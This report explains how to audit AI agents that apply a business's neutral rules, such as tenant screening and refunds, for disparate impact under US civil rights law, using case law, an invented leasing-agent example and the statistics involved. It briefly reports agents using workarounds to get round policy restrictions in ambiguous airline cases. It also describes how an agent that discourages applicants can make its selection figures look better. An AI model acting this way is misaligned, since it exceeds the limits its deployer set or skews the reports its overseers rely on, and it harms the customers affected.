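# Disparate impact analysis of AI agents that apply a business's neutral rules

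## What the agents do and what disparate impact law asks

Under the disparate impact doctrine in United States civil rights law, a business can be liable for a practice that harms one protected group more than another without a good enough reason, even if nobody at the business meant any harm. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Courts and federal agencies developed the doctrine in the 1960s and 1970s for practices like diploma requirements and aptitude tests, which a clerk could apply the same way to everyone.

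Businesses now use AI agents to screen tenants, answer people who apply for loans and jobs, and decide refunds. These agents are software that uses a language model to read a customer's messages, look up records and take actions on the business's behalf. They mostly apply neutral rules, meaning rules whose wording mentions no protected trait. A disparate impact audit of such an agent has to examine both the rule and how the agent applies it.

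### How an agent applies a policy

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes the usual agent as a language model with a set of tools and written instructions. The model makes the decisions, and the tools connect it to other software. Some tools only fetch information, such as a customer's past transactions or the contents of a PDF, while others change something, for example by updating a record, sending an email or handing the case to a human colleague. The model reads the latest message, picks a tool, reads what the tool returns, and repeats this loop until it has an answer for the customer or meets some other stopping condition.

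The instructions usually start out as the business's own documents. OpenAI advises companies to convert their existing operating procedures, support scripts and policy documents into instructions, and to spell out each step as a definite action. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on checking agents that book flights, change orders and send payment requests, describes a multi-page rulebook of conditions that the agent must verify before each action. The rulebook sits in the system prompt, the text the model receives before the customer's first message. The system prompt can also include facts about the customer. One of OpenAI's sample templates has slots for the customer's name, length of membership and usual complaints, so the model receives these details together with the policy.

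Up to three companies are involved in such an agent. The deployer is the business that uses the agent and writes its instructions, such as a landlord, lender or shop. AI companies often call it the operator. The developer trains the underlying model. There may also be a vendor, which builds an agent or scoring product on the developer's model and sells it to deployers, though a large bank might build its own. OpenAI uses "developer" differently, for the businesses that build on its models, which this report calls deployers or vendors.

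Each of these companies can shape what the agent does. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, the business and the user by authority, so that the model can settle conflicts between them. OpenAI also expects a model working as an agent to fill in details that its instructions leave out, while taking care over side effects in the real world. So when the deployer's policy has a gap, the agent keeps working and the model fills the gap according to tendencies it acquired in training, though the deployer may never have considered the question.

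### Where the written policy runs out

Discretion is a large part of the reason to use an agent. OpenAI recommends agents for work that has resisted ordinary automation, and its first example is refund approval, which involves exceptions and judgment calls. It suggests that a conventional program may be enough for work that involves neither.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined how agents act when their instructions are unclear. He audited the airline and retail policies in a simulated test of customer-service agents and found 17 places where the text omitted a rule, contradicted itself or had more than one reasonable reading. The airline policy, for instance, bars flight changes on basic economy tickets but lets those passengers upgrade their cabin, and it doesn't specify whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. In some runs the agent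 took this two-step route, and in others it refused. Across the ambiguous cases, OpenAI's GPT-5 tried workarounds most often, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, a Chinese model, tended to refuse them.

The retailer's two gaps caused no trouble. Its orders carry a status such as "pending" or "delivered", and the order system rejects any action that does not fit the status, so the agent cannot choose how to interpret the rule. The airline's rules had too many interlocking conditions for that sort of check. Its policy stated that the booking system would not verify who qualified for a cancellation or compensation, which left the agent as the sole enforcer. Cao concedes that a comparison of two businesses cannot separate the effect of complicated rules from the effect of permissive software. The mechanism is still plausible, and an auditor can apply it by finding out, for each clause in a deployer's policy,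 whether any software checks it or only the model does.

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tests models on deliberately ambiguous cases. It starts from Amazon's returns policy, which accepts items in "unused" condition but doesn't specify what counts as unused for a given product. The researchers built 40 return requests that depended on such phrases and paired each with ten simulated customers of differing personality. Four models handled all 400 cases, and all four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of them. When the researchers reran the cases, two runs of the same model matched between 28.6% (gpt-oss-120b) and 69.5% (GPT-4.1) of the time.

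These models mostly date from 2025. Newer ones may be more consistent, but there is some reason to doubt that better models will eliminate the problem. Human annotators who read the same requests and policies also disagreed about which outcomes were plausible, so much of the disagreement comes from the policy. In Cao's audit, GPT-5 was the strongest of three models on the clear airline tasks, but its score dropped the most on the ambiguous ones because the test credited only one reading of each. That comparison is suggestive at best, since it includes only seven ambiguous tasks.

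Two smaller findings from *DRIP-R* bear on discrimination. First, extraverted and anxious customers got outcomes slightly more in line with what they wanted, and agreeable customers slightly less. The correlations were at most 0.11 and concern a score assigned by another language model, so they don't measure refunds won or lost. Personality is also not a protected trait. Still, two customers with the same facts in their cases can get different results because of how they talk. Second, across all four models, agents with a "direct" persona refused requests significantly more often than agents with a "very helpful" one, so a business that chose between these tones would also change how many people it turned down.

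*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) distinguishes between agents taking forbidden actions, such as granting a change to a customer who does not qualify, and omitting required steps, such as confirming a customer's identity. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) adds that gaps in a written policy make an agent diverge systematically from the organisation's real requirements. If that is right, the errors will not simply cancel out over many customers.

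### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, forbids an employer to refuse to hire a person because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Under the current text, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, a worker can win by showing that the trait was one of several motivating factors. Disparate impact is unjustified harm that a neutral practice causes more often to one protected group, whatever the intent.

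A landlord who instructs its agent to turn away applicants of one religion commits disparate treatment. If the agent instead asks every applicant for six months of pay slips, the landlord has not committed disparate treatment, but it may have a disparate impact problem if members of one group are much more likely to work for cash and the landlord learns little it needs to know from the pay slips.

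The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power's generating station in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the other four departments. When it dropped this racial bar, it began requiring a high school diploma to move out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new hires for the other departments to pass two aptitude tests. A few months later it let existing staff without a diploma qualify by passing a general intelligence test and a test of mechanical comprehension.

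The Supreme Court left in place the lower courts' finding that these requirements were not intended to discriminate, but it ruled unanimously for the workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII prohibits "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Segregated schools had given Black workers an inferior education, so the requirements put them at a disadvantage at the plant. The company could not show that a diploma or a test score was related to performance in the jobs. It had never studied the question, and white employees who had joined before the diploma rule were performing well without one.

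The statistics in *Griggs* were rough because none of them described Duke Power's own applicants. The Court cited the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, and test results from a different case, in which 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed. When an agent logs every conversation and decision, both the deployer and the people who sue it can produce much better evidence.

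### The three steps and who must prove them

Later decisions turned *Griggs* into a three-step test, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, partly to reverse *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). In that case the U.S. Supreme Court had held that an employer needed only to produce some evidence of a business reason for its practice, after which the workers had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress moved the burden of persuasion to the employer. The 1991 text uses the verb "demonstrate" throughout, which Title VII defines as meeting the burdens of both producing evidence and persuading the court.

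Under Title VII, the complainant must first demonstrate that each challenged practice of the employer causes a disparate impact on a group defined by one of the five traits the statute protects. An imbalance in the workforce is not enough on its own. If the employer demonstrates that a specific practice does not cause the disparity, it does not have to justify that practice. As an exception, a court may treat a whole decision process as a single practice if its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". An agent that reads the policy, weighs an excuse and writes the reply may be a poor candidate for that exception, even though it does all this in a single step, because an auditor can apply the written rule without the agent, or run the agent again on altered cases. Neither is easy to do with a human manager.

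Once the complainant has shown the disparity and its cause, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Business necessity is employment law's version of a business justification, which is a defendant's showing that a practice serves a legitimate need. Congress defined neither "job related" nor "business necessity", and lawyers still argue over how strong the necessity must be. Business necessity is not a defence to a claim of intentional discrimination, so a deployer whose agent treats people differently because of race cannot defend itself by showing that the agent is useful.

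Even if the employer justifies its practice, the complainant can still win by demonstrating that what lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative is available and that the employer refuses to adopt it. This is another practice that would serve the same business need with a smaller disparity. The 1991 text does not define such an alternative. Congress instead referred the courts to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision.

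The order of these steps is not in dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to much of the doctrine, gives the same sequence and the same shifts of burden, but disputes how much each side must prove. Plaintiffs and regulators have used the test mainly in employment, housing and credit. The exact burdens vary with the statute and the jurisdiction, as the civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains notes in a January 2026 report for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Federal agencies have turned against the test since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to stop using it as far as possible.

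### An invented leasing agent

A hypothetical landlord uses an AI agent to handle rental applications. The figures here are invented, but a fair-housing group has sued over a real AI leasing agent. The landlord (the deployer) bought the agent from a vendor, which built it on a developer's language model. The agent handles 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, which differ in a protected trait.

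The landlord's written policy has two requirements. First, an applicant's income must be at least three times the full rent, even if a housing voucher, a public rent subsidy, covers most of that rent. An applicant for a flat at $1,500 a month needs $4,500 a month in income, although a tenant whose voucher covers $1,100 would owe the landlord only $400. Applicants in group B hold vouchers more often than applicants in group A. Second, the applicant must submit supporting documents within 48 hours, unless there is "good reason" to extend the deadline.

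These two requirements leave the agent very different amounts of discretion. Checking income takes only arithmetic, and the vendor could have the application system run the check, much as the retailer's order system ran checks in Cao's audit. The model alone decides what counts as a good reason. One applicant writes on the third day that her employer's payroll office has been slow to answer, and another says he has been working double shifts. A third sends the documents late with no explanation, and the agent may ask him why or close the file.

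| | Group A, approved out of 500 | Group B, approved out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord's rule, applied exactly | 400 | 300 |
| The agent's actual decisions | 410 | 275 |

Nobody can apply "good reason" exactly without knowing what the landlord meant by it, so "applied exactly" requires an assumption. Suppose the leasing manager has listed the reasons that should count, and a careful clerk has gone through all 1,000 files with that list, asking every late applicant for a reason and ignoring everything else about them. The clerk would approve 400 people in group A and 300 in group B. Few real deployers have such a list, and it is hard to write one after the agent has made its decisions, because the manager will be tempted to write down whatever the agent did.

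## Separating the rule from the way the agent applies it

The clerk approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. The agent approves 82% and 55%, a gap of 27. The landlord's rule accounts for 20 of those points, and the way the agent reads the rule, makes exceptions and talks to applicants accounts for the other 7. The landlord needs this split to know what to fix. A plaintiff may need it too, because American courts expect plaintiffs to name the practice that caused the gap.

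### Naming the practice

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wards Cove* (1989) concerned two companies that ran salmon canneries in remote parts of Alaska. Filipinos and Alaska Natives held most of the unskilled jobs on the cannery lines, and white workers held most of the other jobs, nearly all of which paid more. The cannery workers blamed this divide on several practices, including nepotism, a preference for rehiring past staff and separate hiring channels. They used statistics to compare the racial makeup of the two kinds of job.

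The Court rejected that comparison because most cannery workers had never sought the other jobs, and the cannery workforce did not represent the people qualified for the skilled ones. Even with better statistics on the overall imbalance, the workers would have had to show that "each challenged practice has a significantly disparate impact". The majority thought this fair because plaintiffs can demand an employer's records during a lawsuit, and federal guidelines already required many employers to keep data on each component of their selection process. The majority conceded in a footnote that the guidelines might exempt seasonal jobs, and much of the work at a salmon cannery is seasonal. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in dissent that practice-by-practice proof was impossible on these facts.

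In 1991 Congress kept the requirement that plaintiffs show which particular practice causes the disparity. A plaintiff who relies on the exception for inseparable decision processes has to prove that it applies. That would be easier if the landlord had told the agent to weigh income, references and rental history together and approve people who seem reliable. An auditor could still vary one input at a time, but there would be no separate clause to remove. If a plaintiff cannot get the logs or run the model, the process may be separable in principle even though the plaintiff cannot separate it in practice. The statutory wording does not settle whether the exception covers this.

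Balanced overall results do not protect the business. The *Wards Cove* majority repeated the holding of *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that an employer with a racially balanced workforce can still be liable for one practice that excludes people. If the leasing agent made enough exceptions for group B to close the overall gap, voucher holders who failed the income test could still challenge that test. An auditor should therefore measure each part of the process even when the overall results show no gap.

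The landlord would face a claim under the Fair Housing Act, which has no counterpart to the 1991 exception. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Dept. of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), which concerned where a state agency directed tax credits for low-income housing. The Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Act but required "robust causality," so a claim fails if the plaintiff cannot point to a policy of the defendant that causes the disparity. The Court suggested that a developer's choice of one building site may not be a policy. It also said the case should be dismissed if federal law left the Texas agency little discretion.

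One strange refusal by an agent is probably not a policy, but an instruction it applies to every applicant almost certainly is. If a statute requires the landlord to run a particular check, the landlord has a good argument that it did not cause the resulting disparity.

The Court also wrote that the requirement protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". Our landlord might rely on this language because it did not create the difference in voucher use between the two groups. But Duke Power lost in *Griggs* even though it did not create North Carolina's segregated schools. Since the 2015 opinion relies on *Griggs* throughout, the better reading is that a landlord is responsible for the refusals its rule produces, even when they result from a difference that already existed. The Office of Legal Counsel now takes a stricter view of causation, starting with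 what a plaintiff must allege in the first complaint.

### Discretion as a practice

In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether disparate impact theory, which *Griggs* had applied to tests and diploma requirements, also covers subjective judgment. Clara Watson, a Black teller, applied for four promotions at a bank with about 80 employees and no formal criteria for promotion. White supervisors gave all four to white candidates. Someone apparently told her that the teller's job involved a lot of money "for blacks to have to count".

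The Court held that plaintiffs can challenge discretionary decisions for their disparate impact. Otherwise, it reasoned, Duke Power could have avoided liability by adding a short interview to its diploma and test requirements and calling the whole system subjective. A system that mixes fixed criteria with judgment, as the leasing agent does, would generally count as subjective. But four of the eight justices who took part added that a plaintiff challenging such a system must identify which element caused the disparity, and a majority adopted that view in *Wards Cove* a year later.

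Discretion spread over many people is harder to challenge. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the plaintiffs sued on behalf of about 1.5 million women. Wal-Mart set a few fixed criteria for its management training programme, such as a year in the current job and an above-average rating, and otherwise let managers choose. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the women could not sue as one class, without deciding whether Wal-Mart had discriminated. Bloomberg Law's *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* recounts that the majority saw local discretion as the opposite of a uniform practice. To proceed together, the women needed something like a biased test or "a common mode of exercising discretion that pervades the entire company", as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2011) quotes the opinion. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent, excerpted in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Rules Against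 Wal-Mart Employees Seeking Huge Class Action*, replied that leaving personnel decisions to supervisors without formal standards is itself a practice with a long record of disparate effects.

Workplace bias class actions have continued since *Dukes*. *10 Years Of Dukes Workplace Bias Class Claims Are Still Alive*, by Sellers and Webber, who represent plaintiffs, describes later rulings that let classes proceed where managers used their discretion within company-wide procedures, such as a shared pay system or a practice of not advertising management vacancies.

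The Wal-Mart plaintiffs could not identify a single process behind the decisions they challenged. An agent seems to supply one, because one model with one set of instructions reads every excuse. Kim and Eisler (2026), two legal scholars, argue that a plaintiff can name an algorithm as the particular practice because it is a single process. They also argue that anyone can test an algorithm because it gives the same output for the same input. That second argument does not hold for the agents discussed here. When Borkakoty and colleagues reran ambiguous refund cases, some models reached the same outcome less than half the time.

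I don't think this refutes the first half, though. An agent's decisions can vary from run to run while its underlying tendencies stay the same. If the agent is more likely to accept an excuse from group A, that tendency applies to every applicant, and a test with enough repetitions will detect it.

The test case is a lawsuit over Workday's software, which screens job applicants for many employers. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* reports that in May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the suit go forward on behalf of a large group of applicants. The ruling was preliminary. According to JD Supra's *The Class Action Implications of AI-Driven Decisions*, Lin left open the possibility that the software's recommendations reflect each employer's preferences, in which case there would be no common policy. The article, which the consultancy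 Secretariat also published, adds that vendors may train a model on one employer's past hiring and that models change over time.

These objections have more force against a vendor than against a single deployer, because a landlord's tailored instructions apply to all of that landlord's applicants. Updates matter in both kinds of case, and analysing each version of the agent separately deals with them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found clear racial disparities in 4 million job applications screened by one vendor's algorithms, which is some evidence that a vendor's products can produce a pattern across customers. But a leasing agent that holds conversations has more places for a disparity to enter than those screening algorithms did.

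### What could count as a practice in an agent

A court may in some cases accept "the agent" as the challenged practice, but that label gives the landlord little help in finding what to fix. The leasing agent contains at least six narrower practices that could be named instead.

| Candidate practice | Example in the leasing agent | How an auditor can isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule | Income of three times the full rent | Run the rule as code, without the model |
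| The model's reading of vague words | Whether a slow payroll office is a "good reason" | Replace the words with a fixed list and rerun the agent |
| Exceptions | Approving someone slightly short on income | Find approvals that contradict the coded rule |
| Conduct of the conversation | Asking one late applicant for a reason and closing another's file | Compare the questions and reminders each applicant received |
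| Tools | A document reader that misreads handwritten pay slips | Check the tool's output against the documents |
| Hand-offs to staff | Sending some hard cases to the leasing manager | Compare who gets a hand-off, then what the manager decides |

The conversation is the easiest of these to miss. If the agent never asks an applicant why the documents are late, the file will show late documents with no reason, and the refusal will look correct. Hand-offs raise the same difficulty as in *Dukes*, since several managers may each decide in their own way. Tools can also change without the deployer noticing. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that an AI system may use different technologies and datasets each time it runs. The log therefore has to record which model, tools and instructions were used in each case.

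### Replaying the cases

The replay method compares three sets of decisions on the same applicants: those the written rule would produce, those the agent made, and those the agent makes when it has no discretion.

1. Collect every case from a period in which the agent did not change, with the documents, the messages, the tool results and the final decision. Keep the applicants who gave up halfway, because the agent may have put them off.
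2. Write the rule as code. "Income of at least three times the full rent" takes one line. "Good reason" needs a list, and the leasing manager should settle it before anyone looks at the agent's decisions or at who belongs to which group.
3. Run all the cases through the code and work out the gap between the groups. This is the effect of the rule.
4. Set the coded result beside the agent's decision for each applicant. Totals alone can hide errors that cancel out.
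5. Rerun the agent on the same files with the vague clause replaced by the list and with no power to make exceptions. Rerun the unchanged agent as well, several times, so that ordinary variation between runs does not pass for an effect of the new instructions.

This method can misjudge the rule because a log contains only what the agent found out. The clerk in the example asked every late applicant for a reason, but code can only use the reasons in the log. Suppose 5 people in group A and 20 in group B had good reasons that the agent never asked about. The code would refuse them all, and the rule would appear to approve 395 people in group A and 280 in group B, a gap of 23 percentage points. The audit would wrongly attribute three of those points to the landlord's rule, when the agent caused them by not asking. Where the agent skipped a question, the auditor has to contact the applicant or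 report the case as unknown.

### Where the 27 points come from

With the clerk's fuller information, a case-by-case comparison might look like this.

| | Group A (500) | Group B (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass under the rule | 400 | 300 |
| Fail under the rule, but the agent approves | 25 | 10 |
| Pass under the rule, but the agent refuses | 15 | 35 |
| The agent's approvals | 410 | 275 |

The agent's leniency reaches 5% of group A and 2% of group B, which adds 3 points to the gap. Its mistaken refusals affect 3% of group A and 7% of group B, which adds the other 4 of the 7 points. The difference in leniency is larger among people who fail under the rule, the only ones who could benefit from an exception. The agent makes exceptions for 25 of the 100 such people in group A (25%) and 10 of the 200 in group B (5%).

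Suppose the agent, rerun with the manager's list and no exceptions, approves 402 people in group A and 292 in group B. The gap falls to 22 points. Discretion accounts for 5 of the 7 points, and the other 2 must come from something else, such as the document reader or the way the agent conducts the conversation. Significance tests are needed to assess whether differences of this size could be chance. Replaying the decisions also doesn't establish whether the agent is reacting to the protected trait itself or to something that goes with it. Testing that requires experiments that change only a name or a similar cue.

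The 20-point gap caused by the rule itself must also be divided between the rule's two requirements, because under *Wards Cove*, each challenged practice must be examined separately. The income test alone would pass 430 people in group A and 345 in group B, a gap of 17 points, and adding the document deadline raises the gap to 20. The deadline alone would pass 460 and 440, a gap of 4 points, and adding the income test contributes the other 16. The results depend on the order because some applicants fail both requirements. In either order, the income test causes most of the gap, so a plaintiff would be wise to challenge it first.

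The effects of the rule and its execution are partly linked. If the landlord dropped the deadline, the agent would have no late applicants to judge, so much of the execution gap would disappear too.

### When the rule has no exact application

This arithmetic assumes that the manager's list defines "good reason". A stricter manager might accept only documented emergencies, and a more relaxed one might accept any explanation.

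| Reading of "good reason" | Rule approves, A | Rule approves, B | Effect of the rule | Effect of the execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented emergencies only | 380 | 260 | 24 points | 3 points |
| The manager's list | 400 | 300 | 20 points | 7 points |
| Any explanation | 415 | 335 | 16 points | 11 points |

The agent's decisions and the 27-point total are the same in every row, and only the split between the rule and the agent's application of it changes. In a dispute, each party will favour the reading that blames the other, which is the strict one for the vendor and the relaxed one for the landlord. An auditor who has no list from before the dispute should report the whole range, here 3 to 11 points, rather than a single figure.

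An auditor cannot separate the rule from the way the agent applies it by sorting clauses into exact and vague ones. *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust Brief Amici Curiae*, filed by the civil rights group LDF, quotes an appeals court's view that "objective" and "subjective" are "extremes on a continuum". Even an income test depends on what counts as income. A landlord has to decide whether to count overtime, tips and child support, and if the policy doesn't say, the model will decide.

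*Watson* offers plaintiffs a way around the problem. The landlord wrote "good reason" and left the model to interpret it, and that delegation is itself a practice with measurable effects. A plaintiff could challenge it without proving what the phrase meant, by comparing the agent's decisions on late applicants with the outcomes when the landlord removes the deadline or replaces "good reason" with a list of reasons.

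## Measuring a disparity in the agent's decisions

To show that the leasing agent's decisions fall more heavily on group B, an auditor should start from a list of people rather than chats. One applicant may write to the agent six times, and counting each chat separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The list should include each person's group, the decision they received and the version of the agent that made it.

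selection rate = people in the group who get the favourable decision ÷ all people in the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

The landlord's rule has an impact ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. The agent's decisions have a lower ratio, 0.55 ÷ 0.82 = 0.67.

Neither number tells the auditor whether chance could have produced the gap. For that, the usual tool is the two-proportion z statistic:

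z = (a − b) ÷ √[ p × (1 − p) × (1/m + 1/n) ]

Here a and b are the two selection rates, m and n are the sizes of the groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The square root is the gap that chance would typically produce if both groups had the same prospects. For the rule, p is 0.70 and the typical chance gap is about 2.9 percentage points. The actual gap of 20 points is 6.9 times as large, so z is 6.9. The agent's z is 9.2. Courts usually call z the number of standard deviations. At a z of 1.96 the p-value is 5%, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty.

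The 7 points that the agent added to the gap need a separate test, because the clerk and the agent judged the same 1,000 people. The auditor can score each person +1 if only the agent approved them, −1 if only the clerk did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is +0.02 in group A and −0.05 in group B. The difference has a z of about 3.8, so chance is a poor explanation for those 7 points as well.

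### When the measures disagree

| Case | People in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord's rule | 500 | 80% and 60% | 0.75 | 6.9 |
| The leasing agent | 500 | 82% and 55% | 0.67 | 9.2 |
| A small landlord | 25 | 80% and 60% | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| A national chain | 50,000 | 80% and 78% | 0.975 | 7.8 |

The small landlord has the same rates as the first landlord, but chance could easily produce its z of 1.5. With about 41 people in each group, the same rates would pass the 1.96 threshold. The national chain's gap, by contrast, is only 2 points but almost certainly real. The z statistic does not measure whether a gap of that size is large enough to matter.

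The best-known threshold for the impact ratio is four-fifths, or 0.8. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), is close to withdrawing the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies will generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact and a higher ratio as no such evidence. Smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

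In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim (2024) criticize software developers for treating this rule of thumb as the law. The agencies meant it as a way to decide which employers to look at, and they stated in the Guidelines that it was not for settling individual complaints. Raghavan and Kim also show how much the result depends on how selective a process is. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75, below the threshold. One that hires 90% and 73% passes at 0.81, though the gap between the groups is 17 percentage points rather than 0.5.

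Courts have mostly refused to treat the four-fifths rule as decisive for either side. Maatman and Karasik (2021) describe an EEOC lawsuit over a test that an employer gave to conditionally hired drivers. Men passed 95% of the tests they took and women 76.6%, a ratio of 0.81, which the employer pointed out was above the threshold. The judge let the case continue, saying that courts should not treat the rule as decisive, according to Mondaq's *Double Denial in Disparate Impact Litigation*.

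The fullest judicial discussion of whether a disparity must be large is *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. The city's police department tested officers' and cadets' hair for cocaine. Over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive, compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white ones. The pass rates were about 98.7% and 99.7%, an impact ratio of 0.99. The difference was still 7.14 standard deviations from what would be expected if both groups were equally likely to pass. The court held that this was enough for the first step of a disparate impact claim, and that the plaintiffs did not also have to show that the gap was large.

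The court gave several reasons for not requiring a gap of a minimum size. There is no generally accepted measure of "practical significance", so judges would have to rely on intuition to decide whether a gap was big enough. Small gaps rarely reach statistical significance, because few employers have enough data. An employer with a good reason for its practice can still win at the second step, and an employer without one has little excuse for keeping a practice that harms even a few people. The court acknowledged that a tiny gap is unlikely to reveal hidden intent, and that a plaintiff would struggle to prove that any alternative did better. Other appeals courts have required a gap of some size, and Tobia's *Disparate Statistics* (2017) describes the circuits as split.

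The court's point about scarce data is weaker for an AI agent. A retailer's refund agent may make 50,000 decisions in a month, and at that volume a difference of one percentage point will often be statistically significant. In a court that follows *Jones*, a large deployer should expect to reach the justification step often.

*Jones* also exposed an ambiguity that affects refund agents in particular, because the impact ratio depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. The First Circuit imagined a police department that fires 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white ones. The department keeps Black officers at 82% of the rate for white officers, so the policy passes the four-fifths rule. If the auditor counts firings instead, the policy fails, but so would a policy that fired a single Black officer and no white officers. Likewise, a shop's agent that grants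 99% of group A's refund requests and 97% of group B's has an impact ratio of 0.98, although it refuses group B three times as often. An auditor should report both rates, with the raw counts beside them.

The Boston plaintiffs needed to add eight years of results together because the gap was not significant on its own in several of those years. The department objected that many officers appeared in more than one year, but it had not developed the argument in the lower court. A deployer whose vendor updates the model every few weeks will face the same choice between short periods with too few cases and long periods that mix versions. The auditor can calculate the gap for each version and for all versions together, and the pooled figure is more convincing if the gap runs in the same direction in each version.

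### Who belongs in the comparison

The 500 applicants in each group are everyone who began an application with the agent. Suppose 60 people in group A and 170 in group B stopped replying before completing their applications, and the agent closed their files. The auditor could leave these people out, or count only the applicants who satisfied the landlord's rule.

| Comparison pool | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
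|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who began | 410 of 500 (82%) | 275 of 500 (55%) | 0.67 |
| Those who completed an application | 410 of 440 (93%) | 275 of 330 (83%) | 0.89 |
| Those who qualified under the rule | 385 of 400 (96%) | 265 of 300 (88%) | 0.92 |

Every row is calculated from the same decisions. A vendor that reports only on completed applications can truthfully state that its agent passes the four-fifths rule, even though 34% of group B dropped out, compared with 12% of group A.

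Some applicants drop out because they find another flat. But if the agent told voucher holders in its second message that they needed an income of three times the full rent, or kept asking for pay slips from people who are paid in cash, it turned them away without recording a refusal. Discouraging more people can even improve the agent's figures. If 50 of the 55 people in group B whom it refused at the end had given up earlier, group B's selection rate for completed applications would be 275 of 280, or 98%. Group B would then appear to do better than group A, even though no more people had been housed.

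The Guidelines, as quoted by Mondaq, account for this by providing that a smaller difference may still amount to adverse impact when the employer's actions "have discouraged applicants disproportionately" on the ground of race, sex or ethnic group. Raghavan and Kim point to the opposite problem. An employer that works hard to recruit from an underrepresented group may attract more applicants who don't meet its criteria, which will worsen its ratio even though the effort helped. The same would apply to a landlord who advertised to voucher holders.

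Comparing only qualified people has some legal support, since the *Wards Cove* majority rejected a comparison with workers who were not qualified for the better jobs. In the table, "qualified" means that a person passed the landlord's own test, so that row measures how the agent treats people the landlord meant to accept. The agent refused 12% of them in group B and 4% in group A, which is the comparison an auditor would want when checking the agent's execution. The row cannot measure the effect of the income requirement, because it leaves out everyone the requirement excluded. To judge that requirement, the auditor would need a separate standard of who is qualified, such as being able to pay the tenant's share of the rent.

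Some agents choose among people who haven't applied for anything. Raghavan and Kim give the example of software that searches a platform for the ten best candidates to recommend to a recruiter. The pool could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right experience, and the firm can pick whichever pool gives the ratio most favorable to it. A shop's agent that decides which customers to offer a goodwill credit raises the same problem. It is sensible to start with everyone the agent could have chosen and report narrower pools alongside.

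They also warn about a vendor's claim that its model passes a statistical test, because the result depends on the dataset as well as the model. A model with equal selection rates in New York may not have them in Atlanta. A firm can also make its model look better by adding well-qualified people from one group to the test data, or by using a dataset too small for a disparity to reach statistical significance. Results from a deployer's own traffic are harder to manipulate in these ways, if the auditor gets the whole log.

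### Outcomes that are not yes or no

An agent can approve everyone and still treat one group worse by making its members wait longer, pay more or send more paperwork. Raghavan and Kim note that the tests above are easiest to use on decisions with two outcomes. The tests work poorly for scores and rankings.

Lenders have worked on measuring disparities the longest. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US financial firms test their models. Besides impact ratios, the firms use standardized mean differences and marginal effects. A standardized mean difference is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the outcome. If the leasing agent takes 30 hours on average to decide for group A and 42 for group B, with a standard deviation of 30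 hours, the standardized mean difference is 0.4. A marginal effect is the change in the outcome associated with belonging to a group when a statistical model holds other factors constant. Firms set their own thresholds for all of these measures, and one lawyer complained that regulators had never given concrete guidance.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on invented profiles and records a price tier from 1 to 5 for each loan and whether the agent asks for more information before it decides. An auditor of real traffic can take similar measures from the log, though each can mislead.

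| Outcome | What to measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Share of people with a decision within 48 hours | An average waiting time leaves out people who gave up |
| Price | Average price offered, and its standardized difference | Only people the agent approved have a price |
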